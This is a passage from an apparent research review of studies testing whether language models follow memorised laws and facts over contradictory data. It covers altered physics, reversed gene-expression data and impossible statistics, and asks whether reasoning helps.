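These numbers are too small to show that gravity is easier than drag. If the two were equally easy, a split at least as uneven as 4 of 5 against 1 of 5 would occur about one time in five. Chauhan had completed only 22 of 60 planned runs, and only two of those used familiar laws. The agent found the law in both, but two runs can't show how much the conflict with memory hurts performance, and Chauhan does not claim that they do. He also had not finished checking whether each table contains enough information to tell the two laws apart, so the altered law may have been impossible to find in some of the failed runs.

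Chauhan did not vary the agent's reasoning, but in one pilot run he cut off its visible analysis of the altered gravity data at successive points and recorded the law it then reported. The more analysis he left in place, the further the reported exponent moved from the familiar value towards the altered one. This suggests that the written analysis led the agent away from Newton's law, although it is a single run.

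The agent had no warning that the laws might be unusual, but Wiemann and colleagues tell every model at the start that the physics of its world may differ from ours. A model that does well with this warning may still rely too heavily on remembered laws without it.

### Remembering the old part of a law

A model can also rely on both the data and its memory. In the simulator version of their benchmark, Huang and colleagues added new terms to published laws. Beforehand, they asked 14 models to write down the best published law for each problem without seeing any data. All 14 could recall the law for 11 of the 118 problems, and none could for 46.

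Models recovered the published part of the law in 92% of attempts on the 11 well-remembered problems and 61% of attempts on the other 46. But they found the complete law, including the new terms, in only 12% to 13% of attempts in both groups. On a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, all 14 models recovered the published formula, but none found what Huang and colleagues had added.

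When a model had the published part of a well-remembered law, it went on to complete the law about 14% of the time, compared with about 20% for laws that no model remembered. The lower rate is consistent with a familiar formula encouraging a model to stop too soon. It could also be a selection effect, because a model that works out an unfamiliar formula from data is probably already doing well on that run.

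GPT-4o-mini, the only non-reasoning model, never found a complete law, while the much newer GPT-6 found 42% of them.

Models can also revert to ordinary physics during calculations. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) describes invented worlds in everyday language and asks models to infer the rules, restate them precisely, predict new cases and review their own work. In the hardest world, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed none of their 15 runs. They almost always predicted the right direction of a change, but often calculated its size with a standard formula.

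This kind of slip could make a model reject a correct hypothesis. If the model proposes the right altered law but computes its predictions with the textbook law, those predictions won't match the data.

### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, took 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells and changed the data files behind them, but not the questions themselves. They made three altered versions of the data for each question. The first only shuffled and relabelled things that don't affect the answer, the second removed the evidence for the correct answer, and the third reversed the evidence so that it supported another option.

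In one question, models had to choose which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in human tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1, a well-known marker. Zhang and Li tested two altered versions of the data. They deleted PECAM1 from one, and in the other they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that PAX7 became the gene most specific to endothelial cells. All 16 runs answered correctly with the original data, but 11 also answered PECAM1 with the swapped data. When PECAM1 was missing, Claude Opus 5.5 noted its absence and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

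Zhang and Li then calculated an evidence-grounded accuracy. A correct answer counts only if the agent also changes its answer or reports a problem when the evidence is removed, and switches to the newly supported option when the evidence is reversed. Three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy on the ordinary questions and 83% with no data, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%.

The multiple-choice format caused part of the drop from 95% to 41%. If the data rule out three options, choosing the fourth is sensible even when the evidence for it is missing. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the Claude models chose it in 57% of the runs with missing evidence and in none of the runs with the original data.

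The reversed data are a clearer test because the files support a definite answer. The Claude models gave that answer 61% of the time and kept the original answer 30% of the time.

To test whether memory was responsible, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten questions. The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, about the level of guessing, while their accuracy with the original data barely changed (94% and 91%). The share of runs that followed reversed data rose from 58% to 93%. The last two columns of the table give this share for each model.

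| Model | Accuracy, 18 questions | Evidence-grounded accuracy, 18 questions | Followed reversed data, names shown | Followed reversed data, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 35% | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 31% | 43% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 56% | 70% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 33% | 53% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 35% | 53% | 87% |

This is strong evidence that the models could read the reversed data and that recognising the genes stopped them from acting on it. Haiku, the smallest Claude model, followed reversed data the most often of any model when the gene names were visible and the least often when they were hidden. The stronger models seem to analyse data better but also have more prior knowledge that can override it. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 runs, so the exact order could easily change.

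Overruling the data can be reasonable. In one reversed dataset, the gene for rhodopsin, the light-sensitive protein of the eye's rod cells, was most active in cone cells. Sonnet treated the column as mislabelled and answered "rods", as a biologist might well do. Hiding the names prevents the model from recalling the answer, but it also removes this good reason to doubt the data, so both effects contribute to the rise from 58% to 93%.

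However, justified distrust of the data can't be the whole explanation. In most runs that kept the original answer, the model never mentioned a conflict. Even when a reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, the models followed it only 67% of the time.

Zhang and Li found that models that can reason, write code and inspect the files still often give the remembered answer. They did not compare thinking settings.

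### Judging someone else's statistics

Unlike these studies, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) compared models with thinking on and off. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and Qwen3-32B. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, then gave its own estimate.

In one chat, an analyst who has studied 2,400 accounts reports that a company keeps 75% of its customers. The other sources report 45%, 48% and 45%. The analyst's 95% confidence interval, a range meant to show the uncertainty in the estimate, is 72% to 78% in the valid version and 74.97% to 75.03% in the impossible version. An interval that narrow would require a sample of about 8 million accounts.

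Pradhan and Goley measure how far the model sides with the analyst:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

The others average 46% here, so an answer of 65% gives the analyst an influence of 19/29, or 0.66. If a model detected the impossible interval and gave the analyst less weight because of it, this influence would be lower than with the valid interval.

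The average scores for valid and impossible statistics across chats on three topics differed by at most 0.03 for all four models, with thinking on or off. But when Pradhan and Goley showed the same models only the customer claim and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the impossible interval 95% to 100% of the time.

With thinking off, a model can still reason in its visible answer. Pradhan and Goley limited this by asking for the estimate first and the explanation second, so the model had to give a number before it could write out a check.

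Averaging over the three topics weakens the result, though. The flaw in the marketing chats is a p-value too small for the experiment's design. These four models identified it at most 15% of the time, even when asked for a review, so thinking was unlikely to make them act on it.

In the customer chats, where the flaw is visible, some models did react to it. When Pradhan and Goley asked which source was most credible, Opus picked the analyst 98% of the time when the interval was valid and 52% of the time when it was impossible. In the public health chats, Opus usually recognised the flaw when reviewing the claim alone, but picked the analyst at least 98% of the time either way. Pradhan and Goley don't compare thinking on and off separately for each topic, so thinking may have helped in the customer chats even though the average doesn't show it.

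The limit of 0.03 is also doubtful for Sonnet. In the baseline for a separate test of prompts, its influence scores were 0.72 for valid statistics and 0.64 for impossible ones. That difference of 0.08 is still small compared with the drop of about 0.5 from the full valid report to one with no described method or statistics.

The reasoning traces show why noticing a flaw may have little effect. Sonnet questioned the impossible interval in 29% of its traces on the customer chats. In about half of those, it endorsed the analyst anyway. In one trace, it wrote that "something seems off" but still gave the analyst's figure significant weight.

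An instruction to verify the statistics helped Opus but not Sonnet. It lowered Opus's influence score by 0.24 for impossible statistics and 0.05 for valid ones, while Sonnet's fell by 0.15 and 0.17 respectively. Pradhan and Goley count the Opus result as general scepticism because trust in valid evidence also fell, but the much larger drop for impossible statistics shows that Opus distinguished between the two.

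More training in reasoning also made little difference. The gap between the influence of valid and impossible statistics on OLMo 3 was 0.02 after training on examples and 0.06 after the last round of reinforcement learning. All of these versions reason, so the comparison measures only the effect of further training.

### From a colleague's claim to a model's own law

Judging a reported statistic is different from testing one's own law. The chat contains no raw data, so the model can check only whether the reported figures are consistent with each other. An impossible interval doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since the analyst may have made a typing error, and the other sources describe less of their method or none. When a model tests its own law, it can calculate a prediction and compare it with a measurement, and a large enough mismatch shows that the law is wrong.

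The company and its customers are invented, so the chats also give a model no remembered facts for the data to contradict. They test whether a model uses a check it knows how to do. This is an important part of verification, but a model that is bad at it could still give up Newton's law when an orbit contradicts it.

In Zhang's invented worlds, models were bad at checking their own work. When a run contained an earlier error, the model's review reported no errors at least two thirds of the time.

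### Does reasoning reduce reliance on memory?

| Study | What competes with the evidence | Does it compare reasoning with non-reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Chauhan | Famous physical laws | No, one agent that can reason |
| Zhang and Li | Known biology | No, five models that can reason |
| Zhang | Ordinary physics | No, three leading models that can reason |
| Huang and colleagues | Published formulas | Barely, one old non-reasoning model among 14 |
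| Pradhan and Goley | A credible-looking report | Yes, four models with thinking on and off |

There is no good evidence yet that reasoning makes a model rely less on memory. The only proper comparison in the table showed almost no benefit from reasoning, but it used a task where relying on memory is not the problem.

The best evidence in favour is still the comparison of two DeepSeek models in NewtonBench, where the textbook law is always wrong. R1 found the altered law far more often than V3, but this evidence is indirect because V3 may have rejected the textbook law just as often and then failed to find the right replacement.

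Reasoning may even strengthen some models' habit of relying on familiar versions of a problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gave reasoning models familiar puzzles with changed conditions. In a simple card-guessing problem, models replaced the stated setup with a more complicated one involving two cards. The study changed the wording of problems, and a model may be more likely to treat changed wording as a mistake than to treat a table of measurements as one.

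Researchers could settle this by hiding gene names, as Zhang and Li did. They could run the same questions with thinking on and off, and with the names shown and hidden. When the names are hidden, any benefit from thinking would come from better analysis. If thinking also reduces reliance on memory, the share of runs that follow reversed data should rise more with thinking when the names are visible than when they are hidden.
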